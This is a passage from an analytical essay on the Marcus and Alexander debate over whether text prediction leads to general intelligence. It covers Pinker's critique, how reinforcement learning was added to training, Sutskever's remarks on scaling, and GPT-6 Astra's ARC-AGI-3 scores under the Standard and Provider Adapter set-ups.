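
His evidence about people doesn't depend on GPT-3's mistakes. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, which Pinker equated with 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children talk fairly well after three years. Children also need company, since the hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio or television. A partly trained GPT doesn't produce anything like baby talk. These differences weaken Alexander's comparison between GPT-2 and the brain, but not the claim that predicting text produces useful abilities. As Pinker pointed out, a machine can match something natural while working differently.

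Pinker also considers the idea of general intelligence meaningless. He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college rules, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. This is a good argument against the possibility of a machine that could solve any problem. But the system Marcus and Alexander are arguing about need only handle a wide range of tasks about as well as people do, and it can do that without being ideal for every goal.

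Pinker added that GPT-3 couldn't represent intentions, and that this was why nobody used it to answer email or write legal briefs except as a demonstration. Companies now sell language models for legal work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) quotes a researcher at Harvey, a legal AI company, who praised how GPT-6 Astra separates established facts from assumptions, though his praise comes from OpenAI's own announcement and isn't an independent test. Still, the commercial use suggests either that legal work doesn't require an explicit representation of intentions or that later training supplied something that serves the same purpose.

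In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had anticipated part of Pinker's objection. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level but could only play chess. Alexander concluded that AI might do a great deal, perhaps even replace people in every job, without thinking as people do. He imagined alien archaeologists studying an AI that had conquered the world and deciding that it had merely copied Caesar. This is a reason to care what AI can do, but it doesn't help settle the argument about how people think.

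### What developers have added since GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token. Developers of current systems still start with text prediction, but then train the model for other goals.

One method uses human feedback. People compare several of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the model so that it produces answers with higher predicted ratings. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so developers can reward the model for being right without asking anyone. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, which tries to increase the expected reward

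J = Σ p(y | x) × r(x, y),

where x is a prompt, the sum runs over all possible answers y, p is the probability that the model gives each answer, and r is the reward for it. Training on L favours what people wrote, whereas training on J favours what earns a reward, even if nobody ever wrote it. Reasoning models use this training to improve the long series of steps they write before answering. Many current systems can also search the web or run computer code.

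A defender of the 2019 thesis can argue that all of this depends on text prediction. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful answers, so the model has to produce some. If a model trained only on text solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts will produce about five successes to strengthen. A network with random parameters and GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 10⁴⁷ attempts to write one particular answer of ten tokens. In this respect text prediction was a step toward the later systems, as the title of Alexander's post claimed. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* makes the same point by describing reasoning models as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning.

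The strong conclusion gets much less support. If a system needs rewards, code and search to reach some level of ability, its success doesn't show that prediction alone would have reached it. Nor does it show that developers added them only because they cost less than a larger model, though that may be true.

Marcus argues that these additions vindicate the neurosymbolic approach. Computer code consists of explicit symbols and rules, so a language model that writes a program and runs it is already the kind of hybrid he has recommended for decades. In 2025 he made this argument about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.

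His later predictions take account of the change. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his forecasts that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate and make stupid errors, while alternative architectures may do better. These forecasts fit the original dispute better than his wagers on general intelligence because they depend on the method. But companies seldom sell a pure language model any more, so the forecasts could become hard to test. It would also be unfair to credit every success to a system's symbolic parts and blame every failure on its language model. Alexander's supporters can make the opposite mistake by counting anything that contains a language model as a success for text prediction.

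A fairer test would remove one addition at a time. A developer could compare the same model with and without access to code, or train one copy with reinforcement learning and another without. Companies can do this more easily than outsiders, who usually see only the finished system.

Sutskever, whose 2019 remark about perfect prediction Marcus attacked, has since become more doubtful about scale. At NeurIPS in December 2024, he said that pre-training as we know it, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end because there is only one internet to learn from. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the age of scaling that began in 2020 was giving way to an age of research, and that the models generalise much worse than people do.

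These remarks count against the strong conclusion, at least for the amount of text that exists. They don't contradict his 2019 remark, which assumed enough data for perfect prediction. He also didn't propose adding symbols. Marcus took a similar view of scale in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chip power, and argued that both are observations, not properties of the universe.

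### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of general intelligence. OpenAI's evidence included a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives results for two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter set-up preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. The table shows the scores at six reasoning settings.

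| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% however little it reasoned, so much of the difference between the two headline scores seems to come from what it could keep in memory. People playing a game also remember their earlier reasoning, so the higher score isn't obviously unfair. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with the Standard conditions.

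On the day of the release, Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic world models. ARC Prize had found that Astra used its own compact notation in its notes. One line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote programs to handle navigation, combat and moving guards in a maze game, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

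Alexander could also claim this evidence. In 2022 he suggested that the brain starts by predicting patterns and builds layers of abstraction until some look like formal logic. Marcus has long held that reasoning requires symbols. A network that improvises a symbolic notation fits both views, but they disagree about whether people have to build the symbols in. ARC Prize describes the notation as Astra's own, but people supplied the tool for running code. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and without that information nobody can settle Alexander's forecast about deliberately added neurosymbolic systems.

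The two scores also make Marcus's vindication less clear. Astra scored 62.7% at best when it could carry forward only its written notes. It scored close to 100% when it also kept its hidden reasoning, so the notes evidently left out something useful, and outsiders don't know whether it was symbolic.

Marcus denied that the result proved general intelligence. He thought the key question was how robust Astra's world models were, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that general intelligence had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus replied that Huang had confused the debate by not defining the term, and that Astra still did not meet conventional definitions.

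ARC Prize didn't claim that Astra had general intelligence either, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

The argument over definitions had begun before Astra. In early 2026 Chen, Belkin and colleagues claimed in a Nature essay that human-level machine intelligence already existed. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they defined general intelligence as breadth and depth of ability, without requiring perfection. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term had always meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations. They also argued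 that current systems only approximate intelligence statistically. Researchers can test for robustness, but no level of performance could answer the complaint about statistical approximation unless that complaint predicts some failure they can look for.

Alexander hasn't claimed that general intelligence has arrived. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026 before Astra's release, he defined it as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thought AI was already clever enough in one sense, since it could answer questions about quantum physics, but that it still got confused, hallucinated and was poor at acting on its own. Marcus would accept most of that list, but Alexander expected these weaknesses to shrink, and cited measurements showing that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks.

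Work outside benchmarks may be a better test of which of them is right. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review written before Astra's release, found that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. It discusses experiments including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that most jobs require skills specific to one company, which models have no efficient way to learn as they work.

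ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns something new. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. That is impressive evidence of fast learning in games with fixed rules, but it doesn't show whether Astra could learn to run the café.
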